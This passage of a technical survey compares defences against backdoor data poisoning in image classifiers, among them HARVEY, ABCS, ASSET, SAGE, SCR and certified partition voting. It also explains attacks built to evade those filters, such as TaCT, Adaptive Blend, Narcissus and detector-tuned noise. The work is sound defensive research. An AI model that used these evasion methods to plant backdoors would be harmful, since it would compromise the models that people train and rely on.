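Decoupled training, which Huang and others published in 2022, uses a high loss as its signal and arranges the training so that this signal survives. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, describe its steps:

1. Train the network for 1,000 epochs without any labels, so that it learns to represent the images.
2. Train only the last layer with labels, for 10 epochs.
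3. Keep the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss and remove the labels of the other half.
4. Train the whole network on both halves with a method that can use labelled and unlabelled images together.

In the first step, the network trains without labels, so it cannot associate the sticker with "parrot". Its features for a dog with a sticker should be close to those for other dogs. When the last layer then learns from the labels, it fits the many clean dog images first, and the dog with a sticker, labelled "parrot", has a high loss. The method deliberately recreates the pattern in the second row of the loss table.

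The method relies on poisoned images being mislabelled. If the target class is "parrot", a poisoned photograph of a real parrot is correctly labelled, so it has a low loss and keeps its label. Zhao and Wressnegger found that a few such images could make the network relearn the backdoor in the last step.

Their own results for decoupled training vary so much that it is hard to say how well it works. In 2025, with 10% poison on CIFAR-10, they measured an attack success rate of 99.9% for Blend. In 2026, with 5% poison and the same network design, they measured 7.3%. For a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class in both papers, the rates were 100% in 2025 and 3.9% in 2026. Decoupled training was also by far the slowest method, because of its first step. In 2025, it took over 19 hours on CIFAR-10, where normal training took about half an hour.

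### Training a model to recognise the backdoor

ABL ranks examples with a network that is learning the clean task and the backdoor together, so the loss on easy clean examples overlaps with the loss on poisoned ones. Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains a separate reference model to learn the backdoor and little else. They reason that a backdoor is easier to learn than the whole clean task, so a model that has learned mainly the backdoor should be more reliable than one that has learned mainly clean images.

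HARVEY has four stages:

1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs. Put the half of the data with the lowest loss in a suspect set and the other half in a presumed clean set.
2. Discard that network and start a reference model. In each of 20 rounds, train it for 10 epochs on suspects, then use gradient ascent for one epoch to make it unlearn the presumed clean examples that it classifies correctly. Split the whole dataset again by the model's loss, and use the lowest-loss half of the new suspect set in the next round.
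3. Apply the reference model from the first round to the final suspect set, and return the examples on which it has a high loss to the clean set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the clean set.

In stage 2, a suspect set with a higher share of poison produces a more specialised model, which in turn produces a suspect set with an even higher share in the next round. By the end, however, the model associates almost anything typical of the target class with the trigger's label, so many clean parrots are among the suspects. The model from the first round retains some of what it learned from clean images, so stage 3 uses it to remove them from the suspect set.

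HARVEY measures loss with reverse cross-entropy, C · (1 − p), where p is again the probability of the label and C is a constant. The loss ranges from 0 to C, and HARVEY places the cut at C/2, where p is 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, would rank the examples in the same order, so the advantage of the reverse form is that it has a natural place to cut. When Zhao and Wressnegger instead used ordinary cross-entropy with a threshold of 5.0, which treats any example with p above about 0.7% as a suspect, accuracy under the Blend attack fell from 93.4% to 87.8%.

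In Zhao and Wressnegger's 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, with 10% poison and ResNet-18, HARVEY reduced the average ASR of six attacks from almost 100% to 0.9%. Clean accuracy averaged 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. ABL left an average ASR of 11.2% and a clean accuracy of 88.5%, even though the tests favoured it by using the best γ for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack cannot choose.

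HARVEY separated poisoned images from clean ones less precisely than these figures suggest. Under the Blend attack, it found all 5,000 poisoned images, but about 30% of the images it removed, or some 2,200, were clean. CIFAR-10 has enough similar images for the network to learn without the lost clean ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tried to make HARVEY fail by filling part of the dataset with copies of one clean image. The copies are as easy to learn as the backdoor, so the reference model might specialise in them instead. The ASR stayed below 3%, but HARVEY discarded more clean images and accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

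Their 2026 paper also found attacks that HARVEY does not stop. With 5% poison on CIFAR-10, Adaptive Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned and clean representations overlap, had an ASR of 75.4%. A trigger made of low-frequency patterns, which change gradually across the image, had an average ASR of 39.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 51 points. A spread that large means the backdoor succeeded almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others. On a traffic-sign benchmark, both attacks had an ASR above 96%. The later rounds help little if the first split fails to concentrate the poison.

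### Keeping the examples that stay uncertain

The 2026 method selects enough clean data to train on instead of trying to find the poison. A coreset is a subset of a dataset that can train a model about as well as the whole dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger observe that standard methods for choosing coresets already tend to leave out poisoned examples. These methods favour examples the network is uncertain about, because it can still learn from them, and a network quickly becomes certain about triggers.

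They measure uncertainty with entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(c|x) · log p(c|x)

The sum runs over all classes c. H is zero when the network assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. The share of poison in the selected set varied widely from epoch to epoch, so a single measurement was unreliable. The method therefore rescales the entropies to between 0 and 1 in each epoch and averages them over many epochs to get the cumulative entropy. Suppose a poisoned image has readings of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.13, and a difficult clean image has readings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.50. The averages separate the two images even though their last readings are equal.

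The full method, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), has these steps:

1. Train on all the data for 10 epochs. Set a threshold at the average entropy of correctly classified examples, and count the examples above it to fix the size of the coreset.
2. Train for another 40 epochs. After each one, make the network partly unlearn the examples with above-average entropy, then measure the entropy of every example and add it to the running total.
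3. Select the examples with the highest cumulative entropy, up to the fixed size, and train a new network on them from scratch.

The unlearning in step 2 is gentler than gradient ascent. It trains the network to give the correct label a probability of only 19% and each of the other nine classes 9%. The network becomes less certain about difficult clean examples but remains certain about the poisoned ones, which widens the gap between the two. This step matters most for subtle triggers such as WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

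On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, ABCS reduced the ASR of eight attacks from over 95% to an average of 1.8%. Clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence. The coresets held 54% to 58% of the data, and most contained almost no poison. Adaptive Blend was again the most successful attack, with an ASR of 5.7%. The coreset for that attack was 0.5% poison, or about 150 images, so a trained network can apparently tolerate some leftover poison from it. At a poison rate of 1%, a few more poisoned images entered the coresets, but the ASR stayed below 5%. Zhao and Wressnegger did not report results for a poison rate as low as the 0.5% in the sticker example.

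An attacker who knows the method can try to make the model less certain about the poisoned images, for example by giving some of them random labels so that the trigger no longer points to a single class. When half of them had random labels, the poisoned images often had higher entropy than the clean ones for the first 30 epochs, the reverse of what ABCS assumes. One attack, whose trigger differs from image to image, then had an ASR of 30.0% despite the defence, the method's worst result. The random labels also weakened the attack itself, lowering its ASR without a defence from nearly 100% to 71.3%. The test suggests that attackers can partly avoid the low uncertainty typical of common attacks.

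### Why the methods suspect different images

The table compares the five methods. For all but EPIC, the last column comes from Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 runs on clean CIFAR-10, and the other results are averages over the eight attacks they tested on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. Their comparison did not include EPIC, so its row gives Yang and colleagues' results with 1% poison, for Sleeper Agent in the fourth column and gradient matching in the last.

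| Method | Which examples it suspects | What it does with them | ASR and clean accuracy | Accuracy lost on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Lowest loss after 20 epochs | Unlearns them | 25.6%, 88.6% | 11.2 points |
| EPIC | Isolated gradients within a class | Drops them during training | 11.6%, 88.3% | 2.5 to 7.9 points (with 1% poison) |
| Decoupled training | High loss after training without labels | Removes their labels | 28.7%, 92.5% | 2.3 points |
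| HARVEY | Low loss on a backdoored reference model | Drops them and retrains | 15.3%, 93.7% | 0.8 points |
| ABCS | Low entropy over 40 epochs | Leaves them out and retrains | 1.8%, 94.4% | None |

ABL's results were unstable, which the averages don't show. Its ASR against Blend was 35.0%, with a standard deviation of 38 points. In the 2025 comparison, where γ was chosen for each attack, it was 6.6%. Zhao and Wressnegger designed both HARVEY and ABCS, so independent tests might rank the methods differently.

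The signals can also single out opposite kinds of example in the same dataset. A sharp, typical photograph of a parrot has a low loss, low entropy and many neighbours. ABL might unlearn it and ABCS would probably leave it out, while EPIC would keep it. A rare green parrot photographed from an odd angle may have a high loss, high entropy and no neighbours. EPIC would probably drop it, but by ABCS's criterion it is worth keeping.

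If an annotator mislabels a picture of a dog as "parrot", the picture's loss stays high for much of training, so ABL treats it as clean, while decoupled training removes its label. The entropy of the network's prediction may still be low, because it doesn't depend on the label and the network may assign a high probability to "dog".

Poisoned images differ in the same way. Once the network has learned the sticker, a dog with a sticker has a low loss and probably many neighbours among the other poisoned dogs. These traits suit ABL, HARVEY and ABCS but not EPIC. A parrot altered by gradient matching has an unremarkable loss and an isolated gradient, which suits EPIC. The 2026 comparison contains no gradient-matching attack, so the low ASR of ABCS is little evidence that it works against that kind of poison. A defender could combine signals, but would then discard both the easiest and the rarest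 clean images.

### The cost when there is no poison

Defenders usually cannot tell in advance whether a dataset is poisoned, and many are not, so every user of these methods risks losing accuracy on clean data. Li and colleagues reported that ABL lost 0.7 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 with a small network, but Zhao and Wressnegger found a loss of 11.2 points with the larger ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 37.5%. ABL always isolates 1% of the data, so if nothing is poisoned, it spends most of the training unlearning clean images.

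On the same dataset, decoupled training lowered accuracy to 51.8%, HARVEY to 60.9% and ABCS to 61.2%. HARVEY can adapt the size of its suspect set to the data, whereas decoupled training always removes the labels of half the images. The table gives EPIC's accuracy losses on data with 1% poison. Since the other 99% was clean, most of the lost accuracy must come from dropping clean images, and EPIC would probably lose a similar amount without any poison.

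The methods also differ in computing time. ABCS took about as long as normal training on CIFAR-10, because its final network trains on just over half the data. HARVEY took nearly twice as long, and EPIC took 13% to 41% longer.

ABCS loses little accuracy partly because these benchmarks contain many redundant images. To test this, Zhao and Wressnegger first reduced CIFAR-10 to its most informative half, then poisoned that half and applied the defence. ABCS now kept about three quarters of the images, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.9 points compared with no defence. The ASR remained below 5%. A defender who has already pruned a dataset to save computation can therefore discard fewer clean examples without losing accuracy.

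## 2021 to 2026: attacks that hide the statistical trace, and defences that force it to appear

Since 2021, attackers have designed poison that doesn't produce the unusual representations, losses or gradients that most defences rely on. Defenders have responded by training models in ways that create a new difference between poisoned and clean examples, usually using a set of trusted clean examples.

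### Attacks that mix poisoned and clean examples

An ordinary trigger, such as the yellow sticker, leaves a trace in the representations because the network can predict the label from the trigger alone. An attacker can weaken this trace by making the trigger predict the label less reliably.

Di Tang and others did so in 2021 with TaCT, a source-specific backdoor whose trigger works only on images of a chosen class. In the sticker example, dogs with a sticker would be labelled "parrot", but the dataset would also contain correctly labelled cats and horses with a sticker. Researchers call these correctly labelled images cover samples. The network has to combine the sticker with the features of a dog, so the poisoned images no longer share one large component that comes from the sticker alone.

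In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier filters against TaCT. On Tiny ImageNet, FLARE, which combines unusual activations from all layers, found every poisoned image from an ordinary patch attack but none from TaCT. The detection rate of PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off, fell from 93.8% for the patch attack to 9.0% for TaCT. Some of this drop may come from the amount of poison, which was 1% for the patch attack and 0.2% for TaCT. SCAn, which Tang and others proposed together with TaCT, failed to identify the poisoned class on any of the three datasets.

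Xiangyu Qi and others attacked the separability assumption directly in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023). Their Adaptive Blend attack, which HARVEY failed to stop, also adds triggered images that keep their true labels, and it uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time. If as many triggered images have correct labels as wrong ones, the trigger alone is a poor predictor, and the representations of poisoned and clean images overlap. The effect is easier to isolate here, because Yang, Huang and colleagues tested ordinary Blend and Adaptive Blend at the same poison rate, 1% of CIFAR-10:

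| Filter | What it looks for | Poison found, Blend | Poison found, Adaptive Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Unusual activations across all layers | 97.8% | 1.0% |
| Confusion training | Examples that a deliberately confused model still fits | 100% | 0% |
| Beatrix | Unusual correlations between activations | 96.2% | 40.8% |
| SPECTRE | Outliers after whitening | 99.8% | 83.4% |
| PSBD | Shifts in prediction | 91.8% | 90.4% |
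| AGPD | Directions of activation gradients | 97.8% | 97.0% |

SPECTRE had an advantage in this test because the testers gave it the target class and the poison count. PSBD also removed more than a fifth of the clean images in both cases. AGPD's performance barely dropped, so some measurements can still detect poison when representations overlap. The results also do not carry over between datasets. On CIFAR-100, confusion training found 98.6% of the Adaptive Blend images, while PSBD found only 9.6%.

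Narcissus (Yi Zeng and others, 2023) is a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles the features of the target class. In *ASSET* (2023), Pan, Zeng and colleagues tested it with 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.05% of the training set. Its attack success rate was 99.7% without a defence. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), confusion training and STRIP found none of the 25 images, and Beatrix found three.

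The low poison count explains some of these failures. With 25 images of an ordinary patch attack, spectral signatures also detected none and activation clustering detected three. But ABL detected 18 of those 25 and confusion training detected 24, so these two methods' failure against Narcissus must have more to do with the trigger. Pan and colleagues attribute ABL's failure to the loss on Narcissus images, which does not become unusually low early in training.

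Narcissus is easier to stop when the attacker uses more images. When Han and colleagues tested it with 500 images, activation clustering, SPECTRE and confusion training each lowered the ASR from 91% to between 4% and 12%. Each also reduced clean accuracy by about four or five points.

### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

Alaa Khaddaj and others argued in 2023 that a defender cannot tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions. If many of the parrot photographs come from a sanctuary that puts a yellow ring on every bird's leg, a network may learn that the ring means "parrot", just as it learns that a sticker does. Both are small patterns that predict one label, and nothing in the training set shows which one an attacker added. A filter that removes images containing such a pattern could remove the sanctuary's parrots along with the stickers.

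Pan and colleagues are more optimistic, and they base their view on a standard result in statistics, Le Cam's bound. If a detector has to decide whether an example came from the clean distribution P₁ or the poisoned distribution P₂, and both are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

½ · (1 − TV(P₁, P₂))

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. At a distance of 0.5, even the best detector would be wrong 25% of the time. Pan and colleagues argue that adding a trigger moves an image outside the clean distribution. The distance is then 1, so a detector that makes no errors must exist.

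The two arguments are compatible. Le Cam's bound guarantees that a good detector exists, but a defender who sees only the mixture of clean and poisoned data may have no way to find it. A base set supplies some of the missing information. If it contains parrots with yellow rings but no images with stickers, the defender can infer that the rings are natural and the stickers are not. If the base set contains no birds from the sanctuary, the defender would suspect the rings too, by the same reasoning.

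### Confusion training

Confusion training, which Qi and others also published in 2023, uses the base set to stop a model from learning the clean task. The defender gives the clean base images random labels and trains the model on them together with the untrusted data. The random labels interfere with learning the clean task, so the model cannot fit the clean training images well. It can still learn to connect a sticker with "parrot", because no base image contains a sticker. The training examples whose labels the model still predicts consistently are therefore probably poisoned.

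Pan and colleagues explain that this fails against Narcissus because the attack's trigger is so closely entangled with the features of the target class that random labels disrupt both. They also found that the method depended heavily on how the defender weighted the two kinds of data. When half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, it missed all 25,000 poisoned images under both the patch attack and Blend.

### How ASSET separates the two groups

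ASSET creates a difference by training a detector network towards opposite goals on the base set and the training set. In its simplest form, it alternates between two steps:

1. Draw a mini-batch from the base set and take a gradient descent step that lowers a chosen loss.
2. Draw a mini-batch from the training set and take a gradient ascent step that raises the loss.

Clean training images come from the same distribution as the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Pan and colleagues call this cancellation an offset. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the base set, so only the ascent step affects them strongly. After many repetitions, the poisoned images should have a high loss and the clean images a low one.

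For the descent step, the loss is the variance of the network's class scores:

L(var) = (1/k) · Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

where fᵢ is the score for class i, f̄ is the average score and k is the number of classes. An image with scores of 2, 2 and 2 has a variance of 0, while one with scores of 5, 0 and 1 has a variance of 4.67. Lowering this loss makes the detector indifferent between the classes. It also needs no labels, so the defender does not have to label the base set.

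If the training data has labels, the ascent step raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead, because this separates the groups faster. The loss on clean images should then stay near 2.30, the value for an untrained network with ten classes.

This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because the ascent step then mostly raises the loss on clean images, which make up nearly all of each batch. It also works poorly when the network is slow to learn the backdoor, because the detector has to train for so long that it memorises the training set and gives a high loss to clean and poisoned images alike. On a patch attack with 5% poison, the simple version found only 39.0% of the poison and wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean images.

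### Concentrating the poison within a mini-batch

Pan and colleagues' remedy is to apply the ascent step only to images that already look suspicious. An inner loop selects these images from each mini-batch, which gives the full method:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the untrusted data. It will probably learn the backdoor, and its outputs serve as features for the inner loop.
2. Start a separate detector network. Draw one mini-batch from the base set and one from the training set.
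3. Take a descent step on the base images to lower the variance of the detector's scores.
4. Train a very small network on the features from step 1 to output 0 for the base images and 1 for the training images.
5. Select the training images whose outputs from the small network are unusually high.
6. Take an ascent step on the selected images only.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 many times, then remove the training images on which the detector has a high loss.

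Step 4 is another offset. The small network cannot distinguish clean training images from base images, so their conflicting training targets lead it to give them intermediate outputs. Poisoned images don't have this conflict, so the network can learn to output 1 for them. It has only two layers with 128 hidden neurons, which makes it less able to memorise individual images.

With the inner loop, ASSET found 99.5% of the poison in the same patch attack. At 20% poison, the inner loop raised the simple version's detection rate only from 96.6% to 99.9%, so concentration matters most when poison is sparse.

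### What happens when most batches contain no poison

At a poison rate of 0.05%, 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned. With mini-batches of 128, the chance that a batch contains none of them is 0.9995^128, or about 94%. In a typical epoch, roughly 367 of the 391 batches are clean, and nearly all of the other 24 contain a single poisoned image.

In the simple version, that one image contributes only 1/128 of the average gradient in its own batch, and the other batches contribute only clean gradients. If the inner loop selects the poisoned image alone, the whole ascent step acts on it. If the loop also selects three clean images, the poisoned one still has a quarter of the weight, 32 times its share of the full batch.

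Selecting a fixed number of images from every batch would defeat this purpose, because even if the loop took only the most suspicious image from each, at most 25 of the 391 selections per epoch would be poisoned. ASSET instead selects an image only if its adjusted outlyingness is at least 2. This statistic measures how far the image's score lies from the batch's median, relative to the spread of the scores on the same side of the median.

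Suppose the median output in a batch is 0.50 and the ordinary scores reach up to 0.60. A poisoned image with an output of 0.90 lies four times as far from the median as the edge of the ordinary range, so the loop selects it. An unusual clean image with an output of 0.65 lies only 1.5 times as far, so the loop does not select it. If a batch contains no poison, the rule may select nothing, and the training code must skip the ascent step. Some unusual clean images will still pass the threshold, but the descent steps on the base set counteract their effect.

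The final removal in step 7 also needs a threshold. Fitting one bell curve to the clean losses and another to the poisoned ones fails when poison is rare, because both curves end up fitting the much larger clean group. Pan and colleagues instead set aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fit a single curve to the rest, and remove every image whose loss is extremely improbable under that curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is about five standard deviations above the mean. They assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the dataset.

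With 25 poisoned images per attack, ASSET found all 25 for the patch attack, 21 for Blend and 23 for Narcissus. Finding the Narcissus images reduced that attack's success rate (ASR) from 99.7% to 9.7%.

### Results in 56 settings

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other methods in 56 settings that varied the attack, the poison rate, the dataset and the training method. The table gives results for seven attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the average ASR after the suspected samples were removed and the network was retrained. Without a defence, the average was 94.3%.

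| Method | Poison found, average | Poison found, worst attack | Clean images wrongly removed, average | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 40.0% | 0% | 6.4% | 57.8% |
| Activation clustering | 48.9% | 0% | 32.0% | 67.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 51.9% | 0% | 3.6% | 52.1% |
| ABL, used as a filter | 60.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 59.6% |
| SPECTRE | 68.2% | 0% | 3.1% | 50.9% |
| Beatrix | 70.4% | 12.0% | 1.5% | 39.0% |
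| Confusion training | 83.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 19.9% |
| ASSET | 95.8% | 90.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Every method except ASSET did worst against Narcissus, although spectral signatures also found none of the poison in an attack whose trigger differs from image to image. ASSET did worst against WaNet, which slightly warps images, and also removed 8.1% of the clean data in that test.

Attacks sometimes worked even after a filter had found most of the poison. SPECTRE found 96.9% of the poisoned images in a patch attack with 5% poison, but about 80 of the 2,500 remained and the attack success rate (ASR) was 34.8%. According to Pan and colleagues, more than 30 leftover images can give an ASR above 30%. Several filters therefore did worse as the poison rate rose, even when they found a similar share of the poison. When the patch attack poisoned 10,000 images, spectral signatures left 817 of them in the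 data, ABL left 4,590 and ASSET left seven.

The comparison also included self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images. Confusion training needs labels, so it does not apply there. ASSET found 95.0% of the poisoned samples on average, and Beatrix, the next best, found 25.7%. This gap exaggerates the practical difference, because two of the three attacks succeeded on fewer than 10% of triggered images even without a defence.

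When the defender fine-tuned a pretrained network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, ASSET found 97.2% of the poisoned images and SPECTRE found 70.4%. Pan and colleagues suggest that representations overlap more in this setting because the network already has good features for clean images. ASSET's advantage depended on the dataset, however. On STL-10, it found 96.8% and confusion training found 94.0%. In a single test on film reviews with 10% poison, ASSET found all the poisoned reviews and lowered the ASR to 10.3%.

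ASSET takes about as long as an ordinary training run, and it needs a network already trained on the untrusted data. The defender then has to train the final network, so the whole process takes roughly as long as three training runs.

### Attacks designed to evade ASSET

Pan and colleagues also tested their own method against an attacker who had the base set, the training data and every network design. The attacker trained a copy of the detector, then added noise to each poisoned image to lower the image's loss on that copy.

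The noise reduced the share of poison that ASSET found from 99.5% to 60.6% for the patch attack and from 92.0% to 36.0% for Narcissus. It also damaged some of the triggers. Without a defence, the ASR of Narcissus fell to 25.3%, so an attacker who hides the poison this way may lose most of the backdoor's effect. The patch trigger survived better, with an ASR of 58.3% after filtering.

The defender could recover by making the network unlearn the detected images, as in ABL. For the patch attack, this lowered the ASR to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 89.4%. Unlearning reduces accuracy much more when the filter is imprecise. For one of the clean-label attacks, ASSET wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and unlearning them reduced accuracy to 71.2%.

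When the attacker prepared the noise on ResNet-18 and the defender used VGG-16, the ASR after filtering stayed below 9% for all seven attacks. Pan and colleagues therefore advise defenders to keep the network design secret. That protection may not last, because an attacker could prepare noise that works on several designs, as the gradient-matching attacks did.

### Where a clean base set comes from

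The main experiments with ASSET used a base set of 1,000 images from the test set of the same benchmark, which are certain to be clean. A defender who collects data from the web has no such images, and drawing a base set at random from the untrusted data is risky. In the sticker example, 1,000 random images contain five poisoned ones on average, and the chance that they contain none is below 1%.

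Even slight contamination does serious damage. Pan and colleagues put poisoned images into the base set and measured how much of a patch attack ASSET still found:

| Poisoned images among the 1,000 | Poison found in the training set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 85.4% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 0.16% |

This is probably because triggered images in the base set make the descent step lower the loss on triggered training images too, so the cancellation meant for clean images also protects the poisoned ones.

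Other methods have the same weakness. According to Han and colleagues, *Meta-Sift*, a 2023 paper by Yi Zeng and others, found that five defences that use a base set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A detector that examines images' frequency patterns performed worse than random guessing after one poisoned image entered its base set of 100.

*Meta-Sift* also addresses how to select clean images from a poisoned dataset automatically. Zeng and others tested five existing selection criteria on CIFAR-10 and found that none was precise enough. Several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Their own method ranks the data and returns a clean subset of the size the defender requests.

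Han and colleagues used that ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, and caught at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average. This does not fairly test the method's original purpose, because the top-ranked images can be clean even if not all the poisoned ones are at the bottom.

A smaller base set reduces the problem. With ten clean images, one per class, ASSET still found 98.2% of the poison in the patch attack. Ten images are quick to inspect, and ten random images from the sticker dataset would all be clean about 95% of the time. If one were poisoned, however, 10% of the base set would be contaminated.

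The base set also has to resemble the training data. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10, ASSET found 98.6% of the poisoned images with a base set from CIFAR-100 and 87.3% with one from STL-10. With a base set of traffic signs, it flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

### SAGE: verified poison as well as verified clean images

The inspection that produces a base set may also reveal some poisoned examples. Most defences would discard them, but SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, uses them. For CIFAR-10, it needs 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

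So few examples cannot train a classifier without overfitting. SAGE instead takes a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker has not touched, and compares every untrusted image with the verified ones. An image's score is

ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Both sums run over the verified images j. The label gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim is the cosine similarity between two representations, and τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

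Suppose τ is 13 and an untrusted image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned images and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned images were 0.7, its score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

Against targeted attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average and kept the attack's success rate at or below 5%. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total. EPIC, the defence that drops images with isolated gradients, kept the success rate of gradient matching similarly low but discarded more than 19,000 images, of which fewer than 60 were poisoned.

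Clean-label backdoors were harder to defend against. SAGE lowered the ASR of Narcissus from 91.2% to 13.1%. For three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that selects the target-class images most useful to poison, SAGE lowered the ASR only from about 90% or more to between 27% and 46%. Activation clustering left the ASR of these versions at 89% or higher, and confusion training left it at 57% or higher.

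The class balance of the verified clean images mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed around 200 images when the clean set had the same number of images from every class, and 1,500 or more when the clean images were chosen at random.

The two poisoned images may be the hardest part to obtain. At a poison rate of 1%, an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would have to check 200 images on average to find two. An inspector who missed 86% of them, as the annotators in *Meta-Sift* did, would have to check over 1,400. Han and colleagues expect forensic experts to do better, but they did not measure how much effort they would need.

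They also did not test contaminated clean examples or an adaptive attack. They consider the most serious threat to be an attacker who makes the poisoned images differ from one another, because two known examples would then reveal little about the rest. Varying the images might weaken the attack.

### SCR: subtracting what clean images can explain

SCR, by Yang, Huang and colleagues, looks for poison in the same representations as older filters. Natural variation within a class can hide a trigger's trace in these representations, as when differences between green and grey parrots caused errors in the spectral signatures method. SCR uses clean reference images to remove this variation separately for each training image.

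The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data and computes the representation h of every image. SCR then approximates h by a weighted average of the representations rⱼ of clean images with the same label:

minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼrⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², with αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

The weights αⱼ differ for each image, and λ discourages putting all the weight on a few references. The residual is the part of h that the average cannot reproduce.

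Suppose two clean references, a green parrot and a grey one, have the representations (4, 0) and (0, 4), and two poisoned images lie at (4, 2) and (2, 4). The poisoned images are closer to the class centre at (2, 2) than the references are, so a filter that measures distance from the centre would flag the clean parrots first. If we ignore λ, the best approximations of the poisoned images are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both leave the residual (1, 1), while a clean image at (3, 1) leaves none.

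An unusual clean image can also have a large residual if the references do not cover it. SCR therefore looks for a shift shared by many residuals in a class, and examines that class further only if the shift is far stronger than is typical of the other classes. It then scores each image in the class by how far its residual extends in the shared direction. SCR sets the threshold using the clean references, approximating each one from the others.

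Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, SCR detected 99.7% of the poison on average and wrongly removed 2.0% of the clean images. It detected 98.6% of the Adaptive Blend images and 99.8% of the TaCT images. When Yang, Huang and colleagues left out the comparison between classes, SCR wrongly removed 47% of the clean images. Scoring images by the size of the residual instead of its direction reduced detection to 70.2%. The full method removed nothing from datasets without poison.

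SCR needs more trusted data than SAGE. SCR's default of 30 labelled references per class means 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of that dataset. Its comparison between classes assumes the attacker has a single target class, whereas ASSET detected 95.2% of the poison when four attacks with different target classes were present at once. SCR was tested on twelve attacks, but not Narcissus, and compared with eight other filters, but not ASSET, so it is unclear whether SCR or ASSET is better.

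SCR and SAGE filter the whole dataset before the final training run. Among the methods described here that use a base set, ASSET uses mini-batches most directly, but it does so while training a detector, not the network that the defender will eventually use.

### How often researchers test adaptive attacks

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This count contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that such tests almost never happen, but it does not measure how strong the tests were.

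Other testing habits may make defences look better than they are. Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. The five most common attacks in these papers all date from 2021 or earlier. The usual poison rates are 1% and 5%, and only about 5% of the papers test a rate of 0.5%, the one in the sticker example.

The BackdoorBench benchmark makes results easier to compare by running attacks and defences under common settings. According to the 2025 *SoK*, however, it covers only 12 defences and a limited range of threat models. The survey therefore includes its own experiments with five attacks and about 15 defences, which took more than 170 days of computing time.

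As the poison rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.5% to 20%, the attack success rate, averaged over attacks and network designs, rose from 41.4% to 95.3% with spectral signatures. With Trap and Replace, a training-time defence from 2022, it fell from 26.7% to 17.5%. The attacks probably also grew stronger with more poison, and the averages at the highest rates exclude the Narcissus attack because a single class does not contain enough images.

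Results also varied between datasets. On ImageNet, Meta-Sift was the only defence in the comparison to combine an ASR at or below about 1% with a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was below 13%, and the ASR reached 68.3% at the highest poison rate. The experiments used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved some results, although this would be difficult for a defender who does not know the attack. Even with fixed settings, ten repetitions of a patch attack at 0.5% poison gave widely different ASRs for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy stayed stable for most of them.

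## 2020 to 2026: what can be proved about a fixed number of poisoned examples

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, so a better attack could overturn the results. Other methods provide a certificate, a proof that poisoned examples up to a certain number cannot change a prediction, whatever they look like. These methods do not need the separability assumption because they do not try to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. However, they usually lower accuracy, and they often certify against far fewer poisoned examples than the 250 in the sticker example.

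### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each example by showing it to only one of many models. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
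3. Let all k models classify the test image, and return the class with the most votes.

Each image's assignment depends only on the image itself, so inserting one image cannot move another to a different part. Levine and Feizi also sort the images within each part and fix the random seed, so the same part always produces the same model. An inserted or deleted image therefore changes at most one vote.

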